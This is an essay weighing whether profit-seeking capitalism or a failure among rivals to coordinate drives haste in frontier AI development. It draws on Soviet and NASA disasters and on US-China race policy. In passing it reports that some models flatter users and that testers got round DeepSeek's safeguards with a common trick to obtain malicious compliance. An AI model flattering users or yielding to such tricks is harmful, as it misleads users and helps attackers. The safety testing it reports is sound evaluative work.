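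Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, blame economic incentives but don't want to slow AI down. Their August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, gives the example of an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could give a doctor more time to listen to each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The same software allows both, and market incentives determine which happens.

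Butterick makes a different argument against capitalism in *Extinction-level capitalism*, that AI could gradually destroy liberal democracy by concentrating capital, even if it works exactly as intended. More safety testing would not prevent that, so this argument is independent of the one about rushed releases.

### How founders with other aims come to need profit

The leading developers are companies, but several of their founders seem to have cared more about controlling AI than about getting rich. OpenAI's founders worried about Google before they had anything to sell. Lovely's article explains how profit can become the priority anyway. A developer at a leading company told him that its leaders mostly saw profit as a way to raise money, because they expected AI to make money unnecessary. But the investors then pressed for profit.

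If this is right, the founders' motives matter less than their need for chips. A frontier model requires billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and most people with billions to invest want a return. Lovely also cites a New York Times report that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google offered them and their staff higher pay and more shares, and they stayed.

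Lovely is careful about the most famous example, the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. Later reporting suggested that the directors acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, lost $140 billion in market value when he left, and its shares reached a record high when he returned. The episode shows how much money depended on Altman, but it is weak evidence that the pursuit of profit reversed a safety decision.

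### What profit rewards, and what it leaves out

Even people who like markets can accept that profit sometimes rewards haste, since mainstream economics already has the idea of an externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that AI could kill everyone, compared AI in an interview with Lovely to a machine that prints gold until it sets the atmosphere on fire. The fire would be an externality because it would burn everyone, while only the machine's owners would keep the gold.

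Lovely's evidence comes mostly from people in the field. A Google researcher told him that big companies were in such a rush for market share that they saw safety as "a kind of silly distraction". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised Musk's company xAI, said he didn't think intentions particularly mattered under such intense competition.

Lovely also notes that companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, while only an estimated 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2022. If each of them cost $1 million a year, the total would be $400 million, or about 0.2 percent of the average annual investment. This comparison exaggerates the neglect at frontier developers, because the $600 billion includes investment in many companies that were not building anything dangerous, but even ten times that share would be only about 2 percent.

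Sanders and Schneier add that companies fix some problems much faster than others. Developers have worked hard to make models better at using the web and harder to fool, improvements that customers notice and want. They have made less effort to stop models from flattering users or sounding confident without good reason, because people often like an assistant that does both. The profit motive therefore encourages some kinds of safety work and discourages others. Even flattery can hurt business once it is obvious, as when OpenAI withdrew its update to GPT-4o within days.

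In Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), a podcast interview, Lovely said that people who think profit always leads to good results are wrong, but he doesn't claim that it always leads to bad ones. He also mentioned liability for harm done by AI models as a policy that people worried about extinction and people worried about bias could both support.

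A country that made AI developers pay for accidents would still be capitalist. If that change removed most of the rush to release systems, the cause would seem to be the lack of a liability law rather than capitalism.

Critics of capitalism can reply that it explains why the law is missing. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them. Lovely attributed the veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry. If wealthy owners regularly stop governments from regulating them, ending capitalism would also remove that obstacle, so the missing law should count as an effect of capitalism.

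But the owners disagreed about the bill, which Musk supported and Marc Andreessen's firm opposed. Jacobin's review notes that AI has put Musk on the same side as a large trade union, against Andreessen and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, a milder law on the same subject. The industry's influence seems strong enough to weaken and delay regulation, though not always to prevent it.

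### Whether another system would go slower

The argument depends most on the claim that developers would hurry much less under another system. Sanders and Schneier point to AI projects that already have other incentives. One is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built without having to make a private profit. They used existing public computers, hydropower, and only data they had confirmed was licensed for the purpose. However, Apertus is not a frontier model, so it doesn't show how a public developer would behave if it were a few months from winning a race.

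Sanders and Schneier's other example is China, where companies give away smaller and cheaper models, which Sanders and Schneier attribute to a different political and economic system. Another possible explanation is American limits on chip exports, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less computing power. Giving a model away isn't especially cautious either. In the podcast, Lovely recalled that people removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 within a day or two of its release. The developer of a freely downloadable model also can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

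Erich Grunewald, who writes about AI risk, disputed the claim on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Replying to Lovely's article, he agreed that the drive to advance AI faster makes safety harder and that capitalist competition is one source of that drive. But he didn't think the problem was unique to capitalism or that another system would do much better.

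Grunewald wrote that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it developed nuclear and biological weapons and invested heavily in missiles, military aircraft and space technology. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. It also did not seem to develop technology more safely, he wrote, citing the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the escape of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. He added that China, probably the second most capable country in AI, has an industry driven largely by state priorities such as security, control, strategic competition and growth. He saw no reason why the Chinese government would be less interested in AI if China had no markets.

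These examples refute the idea that only capitalists rush dangerous technology. The argument that capitalism is the cause would still hold if private companies rushed much more than a state building the same thing, and the examples don't show whether they do.

Lovely replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview with him, saying that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build human-level AI. Lovely said he had tried to describe the present situation without claiming much about a totally different system. He still found it interesting that all the leading developers were corporations, and he gave two reasons why governments might be more careful.

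One of Lovely's reasons is that governments have aims besides profit. A company that replaces workers with AI can greatly increase its profits. A government might gain economic growth and military strength from the same technology, but it would also have to worry about stability and public support. The other reason is that governments are more likely to pay to reduce a danger that threatens everyone, while companies are more likely to leave that danger to the rest of society.

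The invented monopolist launched immediately because a month of testing cost $100 million and it ignored the $50 billion of harm that an accident would do to others. Suppose instead that a government runs the developer and $30 billion of that harm would fall within its borders. If the government counts all of that domestic harm, it saves $350 million by testing for a month, so it tests.

If the government also believes that a month's delay would give a rival state a military advantage worth $300 million, waiting costs $400 million in total, and the government launches too. It would wait only if it valued the advantage at less than $250 million or also cared about the harm abroad. More aims therefore make a government more careful only if the additional aims favour caution. A government that can hide an accident from its citizens may also avoid some of the political damage.

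### Faster, but by how much

Another reader of Lovely's article offered a different reason to expect AI to advance faster under capitalism. Progress in AI depends on acquiring enormous numbers of chips. Capitalism allows people to own the chips and keep the income they produce, so anyone who expects AI to be very profitable has a strong reason to buy more. Central planners could decide to spend 20 percent of national output on computing, but they would gain little more from this than other citizens, so they would have less reason to push for it. This reader mostly saw the argument as a point in capitalism's favour, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could use it equally well against capitalism.

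The spending figures are consistent with this. Officials would be very unlikely to commit anything like the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend over five years unless they saw AI as vital to national security. Other economic systems have a mixed record. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes in the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that the Soviet Union and China both grew quickly for decades without secure private property rights, but that China's private and foreign-backed firms are more dynamic than its state-owned ones.

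Grunewald accepted that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make the economic system very useful for analysing extinction risk or a good place to intervene.

Even a moderate difference in development speed could matter if safety research took equally long in both economies. Suppose researchers need six years to learn how to test for a certain danger. A market economy that builds the dangerous model in four years will release it two years before anyone can test it properly. A planned economy that takes eight years will have the tests available, though its planners may choose not to use them. But safety researchers also need chips and access to advanced models, so a slower economy might take longer to develop the tests.

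Capitalism could do great harm and still be a poor place to intervene. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, nobody can replace the world's economic system in time. Lovely himself said on the podcast that changing everything at once often doesn't work well, and that he preferred to take particular things out of the market when the market provides them badly. Someone who shares Grunewald's doubts could support the same liability law as Lovely without agreeing with him about capitalism.

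Lovely also distinguishes capitalism from markets. A socialist economy could keep markets but have workers own the companies. Two AI developers would still compete for customers, and the winner's workers would still earn more. The developers would have no outside investors to impress, and their safety testers would get a vote. But workers are not always cautious, as OpenAI's staff showed when they pressed the board to take Altman back. A new system would have to weaken competition as well as change who owns the companies to make rushing much less rewarding.

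### A failure to coordinate

Many critics who doubt that capitalism is the cause think the trouble arises wherever rivals have no common authority to restrain them all. The best-known account of this idea is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a biblical god to whom people sacrificed their children, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He uses it for situations in which competition makes everyone give up something they value and leaves them no better off.

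One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| All 1,000 | – | $0 |

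A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra waste, whatever the others do. So every farmer has a reason to switch it off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything. A voluntary agreement wouldn't remove that reason. Someone with power over the whole lake could solve the problem by making everyone use a filter.

The farms in the example belong to competing companies, but the arithmetic would be the same if they belonged to villages or government ministries. Alexander counts capitalism as one case among many, alongside arms races between countries. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that even developers who had a safety method might not use it properly, because of the advantage of being first, and that a careful developer who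 slows down may lose ground to a less careful one.

In 2014, Alexander hoped that people would build a superintelligent AI with human values, which could act as the world's gardener and stop the destructive competition. Such an AI would end the race, but the plan also gives anyone who trusts their own values a reason to build it first. The emails of OpenAI's founders show that this kind of reasoning helped start the race.

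Alexander replied to Chiang's BuzzFeed essay in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, published on Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies and a dangerous AI could both pursue a goal relentlessly and ignore everything else that people value, but he saw this as a feature of optimisation in general. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism favours whatever makes money, and politics favours whatever wins elections. A developer run by politicians might therefore rush to launch a popular product before an election.

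Most of Alexander's reply concerned a different question, whether Chiang had given any reason to think superintelligent AI is not dangerous. Alexander thought Chiang had not, because a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. He also pointed out that the fear of superintelligent AI began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

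Even if Chiang is wrong about that, he could still be right about companies. A reader of Alexander's reply, writing as yodelyak, saw capitalism as part of the AI problem, perhaps the main part, because the organisations most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that care about little except money. Politics may also be a relentless optimiser, but it still matters which of the two is in charge, because voters can punish a politician for an accident that harmed them, while a company may lose nothing if the victims were not its customers.

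### Whether "Moloch" hides the culprit

Some on the left think this way of talking puts too little blame on the economic system. Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, asked in a blog post why people who fear that AI could destroy humanity won't discuss capitalism. He criticised an interview in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute used Moloch to explain competition between companies, without drawing on political economy or even mainstream economics. Tegmark sometimes seemed to mean capitalist competition, but at other times he spoke as if Moloch were a force acting on people, as when he said that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". Carrigan found this very strange in someone so committed to rationality. He now labels the post as very old and says his thinking may have changed.

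Sanders and Schneier (2024) also objected to the industry's vocabulary. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, they argued that talk of new frontiers had helped excuse land grabs and exploitation throughout American history, and that it could do the same for AI.

Carrigan is right that blaming Moloch can make choices look inevitable. The fish farmers are trapped only because the law lets them pollute the lake for free, and someone wrote that law or failed to change it. OpenAI's founders chose to enter a race they could have tried to prevent. His criticism applies more to Tegmark's wording than to Alexander's essay, which names capitalism as an example and works through the costs. Blaming capitalism can also make choices look inevitable. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic decided not to, although both were American companies competing for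 the same customers.

The two diagnoses can be told apart by what they predict, because each holds something different responsible:

| Who develops the AI | Prediction if private profit is the main cause | Prediction if failure to coordinate is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | Haste | Haste |
| One private company | Haste | Little haste |
| Several rival states | Little haste | Haste |
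| One public body with no rival | Little haste | Little haste |

Today's leading developers are all in the top row, where the predictions agree, so their behaviour can't settle the dispute. The externality calculations suggest that a single private company might hurry if it didn't have to pay for the harm it caused. That supports the critics of capitalism, while Grunewald's Soviet examples support their opponents. Both causes may be at work, in which case the main one is the one whose removal would make the larger difference. If a public body without a rival also hurried, neither explanation would be complete.

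### More competition or less

The disagreement matters in practice because it leads to opposing remedies. Sanders and Schneier want governments to strongly enforce antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, mergers and agreements between competitors. They also want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, pay higher taxes on profits, and have a legal duty to serve more than just their majority shareholders. They argue that these reforms would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

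People who blame a failure to coordinate usually want fewer developers and more agreements between them. In most of the race models, more developers mean more danger, though not in every case. If a court split two leading developers into four companies and all four kept racing, the industry might become both fairer and more dangerous.

Antitrust enforcement does not have to create new developers, however. By the end of 2023, according to Lovely, Google and Amazon had together agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A regulator could make the investors sell such stakes, which would reduce their influence without adding competitors.

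The conflict is sharper when developers make agreements with each other. If the leading developers privately agreed to wait three months before each release, customers could complain that competitors had conspired to keep better products from them. The developers would answer that the delay made everyone safer, but American courts have rejected a similar defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

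This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, the carmakers cooperated to avoid a safety cost that any of them might otherwise have had to take on to match a rival. AI developers could cooperate in the same way to avoid an expensive new test.

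A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid much of this problem. Companies can legally lobby for such a law together, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. Congress could also give a private agreement a limited exemption from antitrust law, as it has done for some agreements that support national defence. A legal limit would let a government combine many developers with a slow pace, although it would have to inspect more companies.

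Sanders and Schneier reject that route. They write that the aim should be to steer AI towards the public benefit, and that pauses and government screening of new models ignore the larger social problems. They also say China's success with open models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. But their point about China is itself an argument about coordination, since it implies that Americans can't usefully hold back while competitors outside their control continue. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

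Rules may also reduce competition by accident. Critics of licensing, which would require developers to get government approval for their largest models, fear that only established companies could afford to comply. On the podcast, Lovely replied that a company able to spend more than $100 million on training a model could also afford to test it. He acknowledged the counterargument that training gets cheaper over time. If the threshold is set at a fixed level of ability, much smaller companies will eventually need licences too.

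Public ownership could satisfy both sides, at least within one country. Lovely thinks the state should run natural monopolies such as electricity networks, where competing suppliers make little sense. If a government took over all its frontier developers and merged them, it would remove both private profit and domestic competition. It would also put the country's most powerful AI under one authority, which would worry anyone who fears concentrated power as much as hasty releases. The merged developer would still face competitors abroad.

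## Haste in state programmes and rivalry between states

If markets cause haste, dangerous work should go more slowly where a state owns the facilities and nobody can profit from the work. The leading AI developers are all companies, so we have to look at other technologies for a comparison. Investigators and scholars have closely studied three disasters in state programmes: the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and the reactor explosion at Chernobyl three months later.

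### A missing filter in Sverdlovsk

Compound 19, a secret army plant in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), dried anthrax bacteria and ground them into a powder for weapons. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes it as the army's busiest production plant, with three shifts working around the clock. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, heard from people who had been there that a technician had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note asking for a new one. The shift supervisor, in a hurry to get home, did not record this in the logbook. The night shift saw nothing unusual in the log and started the machines, which blew anthrax spores over the city for several hours.

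Officials later announced 66 deaths among 96 cases. Leitenberg, in *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*, thinks about 100 people may have died, some as far as four kilometres downwind. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023), the KGB destroyed hospital records and blamed contaminated meat. City workers scrubbed trees and hosed down roofs, which stirred up the spores and infected more people.

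This is weak evidence of haste. The only person known to have hurried is a supervisor at the end of a shift, and nobody seems to have ordered the plant to run without a filter. The accident is better evidence that a state can ignore harm to outsiders, because the army put an anthrax factory in a large city whose residents could neither object nor sue. Pressure to produce is clearer after the accident, when the army lobbied hard to restart the plant. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, moved production to a remote site in Kazakhstan instead.

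The Soviet Union also had a military rival, the United States, but the American biological weapons programme had closed ten years before the leak, after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe the renunciation and assumed the Americans were hiding their work, so they were competing with a programme that no longer existed.

### Deadlines at Chernobyl

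Haste affected Chernobyl from the choice of reactor onwards. In the 1960s Soviet experts recommended the VVER, which tends to lose power if its cooling water turns to steam, but it needed a huge steel vessel that only one Soviet factory could make. Builders could assemble the rival RBMK on site from concrete, pipes and graphite blocks, but its power could rise as the water boiled. Macleod (2016), in *Chernobyl*, concludes that the government chose the RBMK because it was faster to build. Planners hoped it would cost no more than the VVER, but it cost 250 to 270 roubles per kilowatt, against 190 to 210 for the VVER.

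Chernobyl's builders hurried too. In December 1978 the local KGB chief complained that managers at the second reactor were breaking construction rules, "thinking only of completing their components sooner" (Klockko, *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*). The warning reached the Communist Party's Central Committee two months later. The power ministry set up a commission and ordered closer checks. These faults did not cause the later explosion, which happened in the fourth reactor.

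That reactor started up just before the end of 1983, in time for the year's energy target, after its managers had skipped some of the usual tests. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, missing the deadline would have cost thousands of employees bonuses of up to three months' pay. If the plant lost power, its diesel generators would take more than a minute to run the cooling pumps at full strength, a problem that remained unsolved. Engineers hoped the turbine, still spinning, could drive the pumps in the meantime, but earlier trials had failed, and they planned another for 25 April 1986.

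The plant had sent its test plan to the regulator in January and took the lack of a reply as consent. On the day of the test, the controller of the electricity grid needed the reactor's output and delayed the test for nine hours, until the night shift was about to take over. The reactor's power then fell far too low. The operators could raise it to only 200 megawatts, not the planned 700, but a deputy chief engineer insisted on continuing. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the control rods probably increased the power before they could reduce it, because graphite sections on the rods displaced water at the bottom of the reactor.

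Engineers at another plant had found this fault in 1983. The chief designer promised to correct it but did nothing. In 1992 safety advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, revised an earlier report that had mostly blamed the operators. They put more weight on the design and on a regulatory system that was "unable to counter pressures for production". After the accident, Soviet engineers fitted better rods and a faster shutdown system to the remaining reactors, so the fault could have been fixed earlier.

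The pressure to hurry at Chernobyl came from ministers with a plan to fulfil, managers with bonuses to earn and a grid that needed electricity. The military background makes the case slightly less clear, since the RBMK grew out of reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Secrecy made things worse by keeping news of earlier accidents from the operators. But if the test had been delayed, no competitor would have taken Chernobyl's customers and no foreign power would have gained. A public body without a rival hurried anyway, which neither the critics of capitalism nor those who blame a failure to coordinate would predict. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation that explained the accident abroad, called it "the inevitable apotheosis of the economic system", meaning the Soviet system.

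### A public agency and its contractor

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 12 degrees Celsius because cold made the rings slower to seal. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

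Officials at NASA, the American space agency, challenged this advice. One asked whether Thiokol wanted NASA to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred without NASA on the line, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded that the managers had done so "to accommodate a major customer".

The commission also blamed NASA's timetable. The agency had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990. It was short of spare parts and took them from one shuttle to keep another flying. NASA had promised Congress a spacecraft that would fly often and cheaply, and it was competing for satellite launches with Ariane, a European rocket. Thiokol had reason to worry that NASA might find a second supplier.

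State and market pressures are hard to separate here, because a public agency pressed for the launch and a company's wish to keep its customer helped to remove the last objection. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), gives less weight to the night before the launch. She found that engineers and managers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and gradually came to accept the damage as normal, mostly without breaking any rules. By this account, more time before the launch would not have helped much unless someone had used it to question the earlier decisions.

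### How much three disasters can prove

These cases show that haste does not require private ownership or a market, although Chernobyl is the strongest evidence, Challenger is only partial evidence, and Sverdlovsk is hardly evidence at all. They cannot show how often each system produces haste, because they are famous for having gone wrong and are not a random sample.

Nuclear power shows how misleading such a list can be. Of its three best-known accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 happened at privately owned plants, and Chernobyl happened at a state-owned one. This doesn't show that private plants are twice as dangerous, because a fair comparison would have to account for how many reactors of each kind were running, for how long, and how strictly governments regulated them. Secrecy makes such comparisons harder. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from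 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme in that period, but considers it nearly certain that there were others.

Studies of ordinary safety rules offer a better comparison. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Taxpayers pay the fines on a city's waterworks, and the city can complain to the politicians who control the regulator. Chernobyl's regulator had the same weakness in a more extreme form.

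The economist Catherine Hausman tested the effect of markets more directly in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). About half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman found that safety did not get worse, despite critics' fears that the new owners would neglect it, and that some measures improved, perhaps because a reactor shut down for repairs earns nothing.

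Both studies count against the idea that private profit usually makes dangerous work less safe. But both looked at mature industries with detailed rules and experienced inspectors. Frontier AI developers have neither, and their worst accidents may be too rare to appear in accident records like these.

### States that slowed down

States have also stopped or delayed dangerous programmes, sometimes in the middle of a rivalry. During the race to the Moon, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the Apollo spacecraft, but it did so only after a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967. The United States still won the race.

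The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. They had no treaty and no inspectors, yet the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Each side could expect to notice if another resumed testing, but the training of an AI model is harder to detect.

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. According to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the biologist Matthew Meselson played a key role in convincing him. Meselson argued that the United States was pioneering weapons that other countries could copy cheaply. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and it then secretly built the largest programme in the world. Nixon's decision shows that a state can stop without its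 rival's agreement, but that the rival may not stop too.

### Washington's race

Rivalry between states affects AI companies mostly through policy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, trace this in the United States since January 2025. Among his first acts on returning to office, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to remove barriers to innovation and made global dominance its main goal. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI widely, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

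Such policies mainly prevent a rule that would make all American developers wait, because a government that believes any delay helps China will refuse to impose one. They do not set any company's launch date, but military contracts could add more direct pressure, because a company that delays may lose one.

Fear of China explains only part of this policy. The Action Plan also told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance, which has little to do with winning a race. An administration that disliked regulation might have cut the same rules even without a foreign rival. The administration has also not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that it repeatedly loosened limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell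 its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Companies have cited the rivalry when asking for policies they wanted anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones could not train on copyrighted works, "the race for AI is effectively over". Industry lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race gives some developers "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

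These examples do not prove bad faith, because a company can both believe in the Chinese threat and profit from it. But China explains little of the haste in the best-documented cases. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, and o3's testers named four rivals, of which only DeepSeek was Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed models in the second half of 2026, even though China was still competing with them.

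### What China says and does

In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent policy has concentrated on using the technology. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and public services, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Ambitious deadlines can be dangerous in a state that regulates itself, as they were at Chernobyl. But these deadlines reward officials for getting existing AI into use, rather than for being first to build a machine that surpasses human beings.

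China regulates releases more strictly than the United States in some respects. Since 2023, developers there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment deals largely with political content, so it can delay a launch without making a model much less dangerous. In 2025 China also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

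Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public statements can support only a cautious conclusion, because governments can mislead. The Soviet Union, for example, publicly supported the ban on biological weapons while expanding its own programme.

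Chinese companies sound more like their American rivals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims for artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Their safety work has looked weaker in some tests. That same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre works for one side of the rivalry, and the models are now old, but the result is a reason to think that Chinese developers hurry too. It does not show that the state is causing the hurry, because these companies compete with each other as well as with Americans.

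### Whether there is anything to win

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that most technologies have no lasting winner. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but gave his descendants no lasting dominance, and every developed country now has it. The same is true of cars and computers. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having a somewhat worse version.

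Alexander allows one exception, in which being first would matter enormously: an AI that could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became a lead of centuries overnight. But nobody would have time to check whether such an AI still did what its makers wanted, so alignment would matter even more. He criticises as inconsistent those who dismiss the dangers on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, and then say there is no time for safety because the race is too important to lose.

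Arbel and Tokson add that AI development has no end point and that its secrets leak. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but o1's success showed others that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. A leader that speeds up therefore helps its followers speed up too. Leads do last in some fields, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and manual know-how that are much harder to copy.

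They also warn that talk of a race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. The rivalry can continue even after one side stops, as it did when scientists in the Soviet anthrax programme went on competing with an American programme that no longer existed.

### The case for keeping a lead

The best reply accepts much of this but holds that a temporary lead can matter even in a race with no finishing line. The United States had nuclear weapons for only four years before the Soviet Union did, but it used them in a war during that time. An AI that finds unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems could give a state a similar advantage until its rivals repair the flaws. Alexander's exception, AI that speeds up its own development, also looks less remote than it did when he wrote about it in 2023. He doubted that it would happen soon,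 whereas Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI agents do for AI engineers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if the United States is well ahead when AI starts to improve itself, the country can use part of its lead to work on safety. If it is level with its rival, neither will dare to wait. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Alexander cares less about who wins, because he expects so much abundance that any ruler who is not a sadist could let everyone live well. His view requires a lot of trust in the ruler, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

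They have other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. China might attack rather than let the United States gain a decisive advantage. An American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. And a government that won the race might not use any of its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

How much of its lead a country would lose by pausing depends largely on how its rival makes progress. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops for three. If China advances only by copying American work six months later, the gap shrinks to three months during the pause. After the United States resumes, China runs out of older work to copy and the gap grows back to six. If China makes its own discoveries at the American pace, the United States permanently loses three months of its lead. The real situation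 is probably between these two cases. Arbel and Tokson think o1 shifted the contest towards ideas and away from computing power, giving Chinese developers more room to innovate.

Someone who wants to save a lead for a more dangerous moment has a reason not to use it up by slowing down now. But hurrying is a poor way to build a lead if the follower can copy the results. Export limits on chips and better protection against theft would do more, and protection takes time. That was one reason for Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026. If a rival might otherwise have stolen the next model's weights, those weeks may have protected the American lead better than an earlier start would have.
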